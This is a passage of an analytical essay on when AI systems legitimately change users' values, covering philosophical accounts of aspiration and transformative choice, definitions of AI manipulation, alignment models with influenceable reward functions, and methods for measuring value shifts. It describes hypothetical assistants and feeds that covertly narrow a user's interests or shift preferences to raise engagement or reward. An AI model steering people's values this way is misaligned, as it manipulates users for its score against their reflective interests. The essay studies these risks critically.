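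Callard replies that there is another possibility, which she calls aspiration. People often partly grasp something's value and work to grasp it better. Someone who wants to love classical music may pinch herself to stay awake, or arrange to meet a friend at the concert so that she can't back out. Callard calls such a reason "proleptic", meaning that it is provisional and depends on a good the listener can't yet fully appreciate. The standard for the listener's efforts comes from the person she is trying to become, although only her present desires can cause her to act.

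Callard accepts that many values go back to early childhood, when other people managed our development. But adults also acquire passions for food, politics or philosophy long after leaving home. Living in Osaka might first interest someone in good cooking, yet it would not explain the years of effort that followed. This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can direct a change in their own values, but it does not show that the values people absorbed as children were legitimate.

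A weaker standard may be more suitable for children. An AI tutor cannot get a seven-year-old's informed consent to every influence on her values, but it can avoid making those values hard to revise later. Even this standard has limits, because some decisions can't wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents deciding, usually before their deaf child turns three, whether the child should have a cochlear implant. Either choice will affect which community the child grows up in, and as an adult she may be unable to compare her life with the one she would otherwise have had.

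### What a helper may do

In Callard's account, other people can help a great deal. But someone learning to love music can't leave the appreciation to her teacher the way a patient can leave the knowledge of how to cure him to a doctor. Helpers may "assist, rather than substitute for" her own activity, and she should lean on them with "ever-lessening pressure", as a child does when learning to ride a bicycle.

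An AI that followed this rule could explain a difficult recording, suggest what to hear next and encourage someone who was ready to give up. It could not simply produce the love of music in her, and over time she should need it less. Mira's assistant fails both requirements, because Mira was not trying to become a person with fewer interests and she relied on its suggestions more each year.

But many harmless changes would fail too. People come to love football because their flatmates watch it, without ever aspiring to. Aspiration is therefore better as a description of one good way to acquire values than as a requirement for every legitimate change.

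It also has trouble with Elsa. She could say that she joined the cult with only an inkling of what jazz was worth, worked hard at it and now understands. Cults often demand a lot of work from their members. Callard requires the work to be a way of learning to appreciate something valuable, but checking that means judging the result as well as the process. A narrower rule about how helpers behave might separate the cases without judging the result. Daniel's friend would let him decide that jazz was not for him, whereas the cult would treat such doubts as something to overcome.

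### Advice from people who have already changed

In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and warmly recommend it. They can't explain what it is like, because only a vampire can know, and you have only one chance to join them. Their advice is of limited use because they now judge the choice by vampires' preferences. Paul thinks deciding to have a child can present a similar problem.

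She concludes that people should make such choices by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. On this view, an AI could describe the options and how others had fared. It should not treat others' satisfaction as proof that the user would be better off by the user's present standards, and it should leave the decision to the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related argument by Farbod Akhlaghi that we have a moral duty not to interfere when people choose to change themselves in this way.

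Curiosity alone seems an inadequate basis for such decisions. Callard objects that it gives no way to value one discovery above another. *Choosing to be changed* argues that Paul's approach overlooks people's moral reasons and their practical identities, roughly the roles and commitments by which they understand themselves. A prospective father should think about his child as well as who he might become. An AI that advised people only on whether they were curious would leave out these considerations.

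The same problem affects a test for nudges, which steer people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off, as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that this test gives no single answer when a choice transforms people, because they might be happy with whichever option they took. Mira is content with her narrower life, but she might have been just as content if the assistant had widened her interests.

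Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, replaces the test with one that combines a person's values at different times. Suppose Mira would once have rated her present life 4 points worse than her old one, and now rates it 3 points better. If the two ratings have equal weight, the average is −0.5, so the change counts as a loss. If her present rating gets 60% of the weight, the average is +0.2, and the change counts as a gain. The method doesn't rely only on her present values, but someone has to choose the weights. It also assumes that her ratings at different times use the same scale, which Paul doubts.

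Paul's approach works best when there is a clear decision to make. Mira never faced one, because each suggestion was trivial. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit advised people to approach big decisions in small steps they can reverse, such as living together before marrying. But small steps can also hide how much someone has changed. An assistant that warned Mira only before major choices would never have warned her.

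### Wanting what is available

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which adjust to the available options through a process the person is not aware of. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. Someone who loses the use of her hands and works at loving music she can no longer play is changing her preferences deliberately, unlike the fox, even if both end up satisfied.

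Elster's distinction would permit an AI to help people come to terms openly with a limit they face, but would count against an AI that hid options from people and let them come to prefer what was left. Mira's choir still meets every Thursday, so it is technically still available. But if she relies on the assistant to tell her what is on, an option it never shows may have the same effect on her as one that has disappeared. The objection would be weaker if she had compared singing with running and decided she preferred running.

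In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people who accept serious deprivation. She described malnourished women in rural India who had not seen their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to. Nussbaum did not think all adaptation was bad. Children who want to fly like birds, for example, are probably better off giving up the idea. To tell good adaptation from bad, she relied on a list of things everyone should be able to have or do, including health, education, friendship and play.

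An AI that used Nussbaum's list could leave people alone when they gave up an unrealistic ambition, but question their contentment if they had got used to hunger or violence at home. It would have little reason to object to Mira's running unless she had also lost her friends or her chance to learn. This approach better protects people who have learned from their circumstances to expect little. But it also gives the AI more licence to tell contented people that they are mistaken, and it partly involves judging the resulting values, which a test of the process was meant to avoid.

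### What counts as manipulation?

Manipulation is the most familiar reason for calling an influence illegitimate, but writers disagree about what it is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises the disagreement around four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each captures something important about manipulation but creates problems when it is made part of the definition.

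An incentive to influence people does not prove that a system manipulates them, because the system may never learn to exploit it. A system without such an incentive could also manipulate someone by chance, for example if its settings were random.

In this technical sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective, whether or not it is conscious. If the definition of manipulation left out intent, it would include a single random experiment that happened to be covert, harm the user and raise the system's score. One possible test for intent is to alter how users respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence over them, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

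Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence she knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she does not. But it is unclear what she must know. Mira knows that she uses an assistant and it learns from her choices, but not that it has stopped suggesting choirs. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. People can recognise a guilt trip, for instance, and still give in to it.

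Judging whether a change harms someone requires a baseline. If the baseline is how the person was at the start, even learning the news could count as harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss using how the person would have changed without the system as the baseline, but without it the person might have read random posts, used a rival's feed or gone offline. If harm is left out of the test, software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn could be judged illegitimate because it has an incentive to change their beliefs, even though changing them is its purpose.

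More recent definitions combine these features in different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires that the influence deliberately bypass or weaken someone's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) focuses on covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common definition as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists features such as hidden intent, exploited weaknesses and personal targeting, but does not require all of them.

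### Can a feed manipulate without intent?

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, says that manipulation can be unintentional. It defines manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designer, rather than the interests those people would endorse on reflection. Such steering can emerge as a system builds a model of someone and acts on it, and feedback can strengthen the effect. On this view, a feed could manipulate its users even if nobody planned it.

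The answer is different under a definition that requires deliberate action, at least for a simple feed that predicts the next click. A feed that plans many steps ahead could have intent in the technical sense, so it might meet this definition. Carroll and colleagues also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without intending to, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. By that standard, a company that keeps whichever feed gets the most clicks without checking why it works may be guilty of manipulation, even if the feed has no intent of its own.

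The law hasn't settled on one answer either. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the US but not in the UK. Intent clearly matters for blame and punishment. It matters less to the person affected, because an unplanned process can be just as hard to notice and resist. Applied to Mira's assistant, the definitions give different answers:

| Definition | Does the assistant manipulate Mira? |
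|---|---|
| All four features from Carroll and colleagues | Only if it plans its effect on her and the narrowing harms her |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Probably not, since nothing deliberately weakens her reasoning |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Yes, if it steers her towards accepting more suggestions and hides that aim |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes, if raising its score counts as having a goal |
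| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Perhaps, because it targets her personally but may not exploit a weakness |
| *Responsible Personalisation* | Yes, if it exploits her habits mainly to serve its score |

Telling Mira about the score would change some of these answers, because the assistant's aim would no longer be hidden. But a notice she read once and forgot might not stop her interests from narrowing. An influence can therefore fail to meet a definition of manipulation and still do badly on Ammann's test.

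Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. The assistant could ask Mira on the first day which interests she would be sorry to lose, then tell her when one of them was fading. She could then change course, or decide that she preferred running after all. Carroll and colleagues warn that companies' interests conflict with some of these wishes, and that it may be wrong to respect other wishes. For example, a developer that scores its assistant by how many suggestions users accept would have little reason to remind Mira about the choir if she usually turned it down.

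## How can value systems be compared if the judges were influenced?

Suppose Clara rates reading 8 out of 10 and another activity, X, 3 out of 10. An AI system then steers her towards X for a year, after which she rates reading 4 and X 9. The later Clara approves of the change, but the earlier Clara would have objected. Most people would side with the earlier Clara if X is scrolling through an addictive feed, but probably with the later one if X is playing the cello. The ratings are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the change was good.

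Reading and the cello are closer to tastes than to values, but the same problem arises when someone comes to care more about status and less about friends.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI developers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores everything the AI does. They instead give a person a different reward function for each "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgments. The AI's actions can move her from one state to another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best according to every reward function she could come to have. Clara's situation is ambiguous because her earlier self wants to spend her evenings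 reading and her later self wants to spend them on X.

They compare eight notions of alignment, each a different rule about whose scores count. The table applies them to Clara, assuming that the AI plans a year ahead, that her ratings change suddenly after 30 days of X, and that they would not have changed without the AI.

| Notion | What the AI maximises | Would the AI change Clara? | Main weakness |
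|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day's score from Clara as she is that day | Yes | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The whole year's score from Clara as she is at the end | Yes | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The whole year's score from Clara as she is at the start | No | It can lock in her present values, good or bad |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores from Clara as she would have been without the AI | No | It gives no credit for improvements she needed the AI to make |
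| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how her values would have developed | No | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The next score only | No | The AI is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Scores from a version of Clara that someone has declared correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to know which version is correct |
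| ParetoUD | Improvements over inaction that no possible Clara would object to | No | Inaction may be the only option left |

Under real-time reward, an AI could change Clara against her wishes while trying to satisfy her. For the first 30 days she gives each evening a 3 instead of an 8, which lowers her total by 150 points. After that she gives each evening a 9, one point more than before, so the higher scores make up the loss after another 150 days. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases with one irreversible change, an AI that plans far enough ahead always gets more real-time reward by changing the person if she would then give higher scores on average.

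Recommender systems that plan ahead for engagement come close to real-time reward. Training chatbots on human ratings is more like final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Initial reward seems safer because the AI gains nothing by changing the judge, but the AI may still change her. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI serving his initial self would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

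ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is one of the most cautious rules. It lets the AI act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. That rules out changing Clara, because her earlier self would lose five points a day.

None of these rules distinguishes the feed from the cello. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this problem with two cases. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the sofa. The sceptical Bob and the tired Diana both rate the AI's intervention −100 and being left alone 10, while the believing Bob and the energised Diana rate them 100 and −100. The two cases are mathematically identical, but many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Any rule that uses only the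 scores must give the same answer in both cases, so by those people's standards it will get at least one wrong.

One reply is that a fuller model would include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that developers could include everything relevant. Their model also doesn't let people directly score a change in themselves. If it did, the earlier Clara could have said she would welcome learning to love the cello but not learning to love a feed. That would separate the two cases, but only for changes she could foresee.

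These examples show that every rule can fail, but not how often each would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

### What Clara would have valued anyway

The natural shifts reward uses a counterfactual baseline, what Clara would have valued without the AI. It resembles an approach from Carroll's 2022 simulations and accounts for the ways people change anyway. If a friend was about to get Clara interested in the cello, the baseline would include that interest, and an AI that kept her reading instead would score badly.

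But suppose she would never have tried the cello on her own. Then the baseline Clara still rates it 3 and counts the change as a loss, just as she would with the feed. So the baseline helps show how much of a change the system caused, but not whether the change was good.

Influence can also affect the baseline, which researchers would estimate from people similar to Clara who didn't use the system. If those people use rival systems with the same effects, or have friends who do, their values will have shifted too. Researchers could instead use people from before such systems existed, but television and advertising had influenced those people, and they had never faced some of today's questions. A "natural" change therefore only means one that this particular system didn't cause.

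### Averaging a person's selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects the idea that a person has one true set of values by which to judge all the others. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, which is why he applies a weighted average to nudges.

If the earlier and the later Clara get equal weight, reading and X tie at 6, so any difference in the weights determines which scores higher.

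The result also depends on how many selves hold each set of values. If each of ten years has equal weight, X wins by 7.8 to 4.8 when the change comes after two years, and reading wins by 7.2 to 4.2 when it comes after eight. With equal weights, if a system changed people early in life, most of their selves would favor the change. Pettigrew's method allows unequal weights, so one could give less weight to selves that a system had manipulated. But someone would first have to decide whether the change was manipulation, and a system may have influenced that person too.

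### Would reflection correct the influence?

People sometimes change their minds about a value just by thinking, so perhaps the right judge is the person Clara would be after careful reflection. She could use a method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, comparing her judgments about particular cases with general principles and revising whichever seem less secure until they all fit together. She might notice that her evenings on the feed conflict with her belief that she shouldn't waste time.

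This could expose a change that affected only some of her judgments, but it would work less well if the change were thorough. If the feed has also convinced her that reading is pretentious and that evenings are for relaxing, her judgments already fit together. If it has convinced her of only one of these, she might resolve the conflict by giving up what remains of her old values.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version for AI, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. More knowledge would help if Clara's new values depended on false beliefs, or if learning how the feed works would put her off it. But who we wish we were depends on what we value now. The earlier Clara may have wished she were better read, while the later Clara may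 wish she had more followers. If the AI starts from the later Clara, it could conclude that a wiser and better-informed Clara would still want followers.

The idealised judge also doesn't exist, so an AI would have to predict what she would say. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" would have to know and perceive everything. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes whose wishes the AI infers from their behaviour. They would rather write down what people care about in a form that anyone can check.

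A long simulated reflection could also go wrong, for example through one of the false but persuasive arguments that worried Dai. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can use that claim to overrule what people say they want.

### Dividing confidence between moral views

Judges who are unsure which moral view is right could divide their confidence between several. Suppose a judge is 60% confident in a view that rates a change slightly good, at +1, and 40% confident in a view that rates it very bad, at −10. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes two methods she could use. Under My Favorite Theory, she would follow the view she finds most credible and accept the change. Under the other method, she would weight each view's rating by her confidence in it, which gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, and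 reject the change. Weighting takes account of how good or bad the change is under each view, but it assumes that a point means the same in both.

A system could also influence the judge's confidence. Under My Favorite Theory, it would only have to keep her confidence in the favourable view above 50%, while with weighting it would have to raise that confidence above about 91%. Weighting therefore gives some protection when the change would be a disaster according to a view the judge still finds slightly plausible.

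Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. An argument that misled one member might not mislead the others, but members trained on the same text might all have been influenced by it in the same way. The rule also favours inaction, as ParetoUD does. This is a sensible safeguard against an AI doing something terrible, but if a system has already changed people's values, inaction leaves the change in place.

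### Asking people which value is wiser

In a Meaning Alignment Institute paper, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe a way to combine many people's judgments about particular changes in values into a "moral graph." An arrow from value A to value B means that most people who considered the pair thought B wiser than A in a given situation. B is wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs A, because B clarifies what was important about A or balances it with something else that matters. For example, participants thought it wiser for a chatbot to help people put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints.

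Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when deciding, and summarised each answer on a "values card". The cards are more precise than a word like "honesty", which two people may use while paying attention to different things. GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser.

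The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, which lets support build up along chains of arrows. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "informed autonomy". It rose towards the top as more people took part, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

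Unlike Clara's scores, a values card records reasons, and these could show a difference between the cello and the feed. Clara might say of the cello that she listens for ways to shape a phrase, and other people could recognise this as worth caring about. If all she can say for the feed is that it stops her being bored, the interviewer would probably reject that reason because it is only a means to something else.

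The main weakness is that much of the process depends on GPT-4. It conducted the interviews, proposed which values might be wiser versions of others and wrote the stories, following instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model's biases could affect the graph and that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could measure the stories' influence by showing some participants an equally convincing story about the opposite change.

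They also argue that values are hard to fake, because people only learn what to pay attention to by living according to a value. This is a good defence against slogans, but it wouldn't detect the influence of a feed that someone had used every day for ten years. The satisfaction of so many participants doesn't rule out this influence either, since people may be satisfied with values that a system gave them.

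*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about other methods. When people work out what they want in a long conversation with an AI, it becomes hard to tell their own preferences from suggestions they merely accepted. Some researchers propose "laundering" preferences, or correcting them for biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that this first requires a view of what counts as a bias, which the preferences themselves can't supply.

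They propose saying in advance what would make a change an improvement. A new value might correct an omission in an old one, or explain how two conflicting values fit together. Respect for the person one is talking to, for example, can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman says an AI assistant should alter people's values only by helping them become wiser. Such criteria give judges something more definite to check than whether they approve. But judges still have to decide what counts as an omission, and the later Clara may think her old love of reading left out fun.

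### Does it matter where a value came from?

Suppose Clara learns that the AI was optimising for time spent on X, whether or not X was good for her. Does that give her a reason to distrust her new rating? Dale and Saad discuss a similar question about evolution, using an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. His belief could still be true by coincidence, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it.

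Evolutionary debunking arguments apply this reasoning to values. Their premise is that natural selection shaped our values and favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, whether or not this matches any truth about what is good. If so, those values lack justification, though some may still be correct. The argument seems to apply at least as well to values shaped by an AI that optimises for engagement, because its designers can look up its objective.

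The strength of Clara's approval as evidence that X is worthwhile depends on how likely she was to approve even if it weren't. Suppose a judge starts out 50% confident that X is worthwhile. If the AI would have won Clara over 90% of the time whether or not X was worthwhile, her approval should leave the judge at 50%. Now suppose she had tried X on her own, and that people who try an activity this way come to approve of it 90% of the time if it is worthwhile and 30% of the time if it isn't. Her approval should then raise the judge's confidence to 75%.

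Many people also came to love the cello long before any app could have encouraged them. If an app optimised for engagement gave Clara her love of the cello, her approval would be poor evidence that the cello is worthwhile, but those people's approval would still count.

A value isn't bad just because someone acquired it in a bad way. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges him into adopting a child, whom he then comes to love. He thinks the government would have overstepped its role, but nobody would tell him to stop loving the child.

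Debunking can also go too far. Clara's parents may have encouraged her to read because it would help her at school, so the same argument could undermine her earlier rating. Dale and Saad distinguish local arguments, which apply to particular values, from global ones, which apply to every value in a domain such as morality. A local argument could count against the feed's influence without counting against reading. A global one would also undermine the judgments of anyone trying to correct that influence, but Dale and Saad suggest that global arguments are the least plausible.

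People and AIs could also use these arguments selectively. Dale and Saad warn that an AI might seek out debunking arguments against values it would prefer to replace. A company could similarly tell its users true stories about where their religious or family loyalties came from while saying nothing about why they like its product.

Partly for such reasons, Dale and Saad would rather an AI changed its values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much. They suggest testing their parliament of AIs by showing it fabricated evidence that people believe early death is bad only because of an accident of evolution. The AIs would then vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget. If the killing required a unanimous vote, a single vote against it would be enough to pass the test. Their caution makes sense for an AI that starts out with decent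 values, but it is less helpful to people whose values an AI system has already changed.

### Realists and anti-realists

How much a value's origin matters also depends on what makes something valuable. Moral realists think some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, so to them the feed could be worthless even if it made everyone love it. The influenced judges would then be unreliable, like thermometers someone had tampered with, and the remedy would be to find better judges.

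Anti-realists think value depends on people's attitudes. On the simplest version of this view, X is good for the later Clara because she prefers it, and learning where her preference came from doesn't make it mistaken. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody can debunk a rule of table manners by showing that history could have produced a different one, because people's attitudes make it a rule.

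But some anti-realists have grounds to object to the feed. Constructivists think moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure would produce from people's attitudes. If that procedure is informed reflection, and Clara would lose interest in the feed once she knew how it had influenced her, her new rating is mistaken by this standard too. Realists and constructivists could agree in many such cases. They would be more likely to disagree if Clara knew everything about the feed, reflected carefully and still preferred it.

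### Would everyone end up with the same values?

If careful reflection eventually led everyone to the same values, it wouldn't matter much where they started or what had influenced them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that reflection would produce such agreement.

People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement could break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more directly. A life designed for the most intense pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could become large ones as they reflect more.

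Apparent moral progress may not show that people are converging on the truth, because whatever shaped modern values also shaped the people who now call them progress. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might hold more authoritarian values and regard those as an improvement. The problem of influenced judges can therefore affect a whole civilisation, and it existed long before AI.

Forethought considers convergence more likely if realism is true, but far from certain. The correct morality might seem alien to most people, so they might refuse to follow it or avoid learning about it. If anti-realism is true, reflection leaves too many choices open for convergence to be likely. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences were best. They would also have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how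 far they were willing to move from their present values. An influenced person might make these choices differently.

This is a strong case against the kind of agreement Forethought has in mind, which would have to be precise enough to produce a nearly ideal future. Judging a feed requires much less agreement. People who disagree about the best possible life can still agree that a feed is bad if it leaves its users miserable and unable to stop using it.

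Agreement after reflection would also be weak evidence if everyone had reflected using the same AI model, because the model's influence, rather than the truth, could have led them to agree. The agreement would be stronger evidence if they had used different advisers or none.

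## What would a working evaluation measure?

A full evaluation would determine whether anyone's values changed, whether the system caused the change, whether it lasts after people stop using the system, and whether it is for the better. People can measure whether AI changes values before they agree on what makes values good.

Existing questionnaires can detect a moderate shift in broad groups of values, and a randomised experiment can show whether one product caused it. Researchers could test whether a shift lasts simply by asking again later, but none of the AI experiments described earlier measured value priorities beyond a single session. No agreed method exists for deciding whether a change is good, though researchers can collect evidence to help people decide.

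### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz questionnaire | Shifts in the relative weight of values, and whether they fit the pattern of a real change | Changes in what a value means to someone |
| Moral vignettes | Changed verdicts on particular cases | Whether a value changed or only a belief about the case |
| Population surveys | Slow change across a country or between generations | What caused the change |
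| Observed behaviour, such as donations or time use | Changes that affect real choices | Whether values, beliefs, money or the available options caused the change |

To avoid repeating questions, Rahman and colleagues split the 57 portraits of the revised Schwartz questionnaire into three forms of 19, which they first tried on 100 people. For the four broad groups of values, scores on different forms correlated at 0.79 on average, which is good for such short forms. But the forms' average scores differed by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the chatbots' effect. Rahman and colleagues therefore varied the order of the forms, because if everyone had taken the same form before the conversation and the same other form after it, a difference between forms could have been mistaken for a change in values.

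Asking people about their values can also change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. The groups being compared in a study should therefore answer the same questions at the same times. An extra group could answer only at the end, which would show how much the earlier questions had affected the other groups.

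Vignettes, like portraits, should be new each time. Behaviour is the best check on whether a change matters outside the questionnaire. Rahman and colleagues collected written advice on real dilemmas but did not score which side it favoured. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people who came to value success more also recommended it more.

The instruments are most informative when used together. If AI made people value success more, their questionnaire answers, their verdicts on new dilemmas and how they spend a free Saturday should all change. If only their verdicts changed, the cause would more likely be a change in beliefs than a change in values.

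### Why not ask people whether AI changed them?

A values questionnaire also relies on self-report, but it asks people what matters to them, not whether AI has influenced them, which they seem to judge poorly. In the experiments described earlier, most users of biased writing assistants did not notice the bias, and people's ratings of their chatbot did not predict how much their values changed.

People can also make the opposite mistake. For example, someone might blame a chatbot for a change that came from a new job. An evaluation should still ask people what they noticed, because this bears on whether a change was legitimate, but it should not use their answers to decide whether a change occurred.

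Even a good questionnaire could miss a change that affected everyone. Suppose Mira and all her colleagues become more ambitious. When she rates how similar she is to someone who thinks success is very important, she may compare herself with her colleagues and give the same answer as before. Records of how she spends her time might reveal the change.

### How many people would a study need?

Suppose researchers compare the average scores of two equal groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people they need in each group is about:

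*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the other 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold from 50% to 80%.

| Effect size (*d*) | For comparison | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Roughly the shift straight after a chatbot conversation | 98 |
| 0.2 | Nearly three decades of ordinary change in adults | 393 |
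| 0.1 | About 14 years of ordinary change | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | About 7 years of ordinary change | 6,280 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, which is a problem because small, lasting effects matter most. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations that fades within an hour affects only the decisions people make in that hour, while a shift of 0.1 that persists affects every later decision and could add to other shifts. An experiment with 100 people in each group can detect the brief shift in an afternoon, but detecting the lasting one takes thousands of people and months or years of follow-up.

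Imprecise measurement further increases the number of people needed. If two short forms correlate at about 0.76, the average reliability that Rahman and colleagues report, a true shift of 0.1 will appear as about 0.087, and each group will need nearly 2,100 people. Longer questionnaires reduce this problem but may make more people drop out.

### Finding people to compare with

A study also needs a comparison group, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that a human baseline free of AI's influence still exists. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still read articles written with one and have friends who use one.

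Suppose a chatbot has shifted its users' values by 0.20 standard deviations and non-users' values by 0.15, through their friends and the media. A study comparing the two groups will find a difference of only 0.05, and will need 6,280 people in each group to detect it. The result would show how much using the chatbot shifts one person's values in a society that already uses it, which may be enough for a regulator judging a single product. But it would greatly understate AI's effect on the society.

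Researchers have several partial substitutes for a population that hasn't been exposed to AI. A company can keep a random group of users on an older or less personalised version of its system. This gives a clean comparison between versions, but both groups still use AI, and outsiders can't set it up without the company's help.

Companies also often release a feature in some places before others. Until the last place gets the feature, researchers can compare places that have it with places still waiting, which can reveal effects that spread from person to person. The comparison is most convincing if the order of release is random. Assigning whole places takes many more people than assigning individuals would, because people in the same place tend to resemble each other. Suppose researchers assign whole schools of 100 pupils, and 5% of the variation in pupils' values is between schools. They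 would need 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, times as many pupils. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 9,300 pupils, from 94 schools, in each group.

Surveys from before November 2022 show what people valued before ChatGPT, although most respondents in rich countries had already used algorithmic feeds for years. Wars and inflation have also affected people since then, so a difference between old and new surveys doesn't show that AI caused the change.

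Forecasts could in principle estimate what people would have valued without AI. The philosopher John Danaher calls the study of future values "axiological futurism". *Predicting what future people value*, an introduction to the subject, suggests studying past changes in values and asking which values competition will favour. When a commenter asked what the field had achieved, the author pointed to important considerations but did not claim any successful predictions. A forecast would also have to be extremely accurate, because an error of 0.1 standard deviations would be larger than the change expected in an adult over ten years and could hide an equally large effect of AI. Forecasts may also influence the values they predict. If a company expected people to care more about convenience and designed its assistant to suit them, it might help make the forecast come true.

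### Setting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose that developers measure and limit their systems' influence on users. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values. Their model tracks these separately from a person's beliefs about the world. It also separates what the AI does from how designers present it, so researchers can ask whether the algorithm or the interface caused a change.

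The framework requires a system to avoid creating conflict between the layers, produce results people endorse later, limit its influence, avoid making people's factual errors worse, and preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want. The requirement about factual errors is the easiest to test now, because researchers can quiz people before and after they use a system. The quiz would also help separate changes in values from changes in beliefs. Later endorsement is harder to use as a test, because the person judging the result may have adopted the system's values.

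The limit on influence compares a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline. At each time *t*, the gap is:

Δ(*t*) = distance between expected preferences with the system and with the baseline

The gap must never exceed a maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget, so that small, lasting effects also count. Suppose researchers measure the gap every month for a year and set the budget at 0.5. A chatbot that shifts someone by 0.3 for one month stays within the budget. One that shifts her by only 0.05, but for all twelve months, adds up to 0.6, which exceeds the budget.

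Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit how fast people change, but their definition limits how far a person can be from the baseline at any time, however quickly she got there. A speed limit would apply to how much that distance changes from one month to the next. Researchers would also have to avoid averaging over all users, because a system that made half of them more ambitious and half less so would appear to have no effect.

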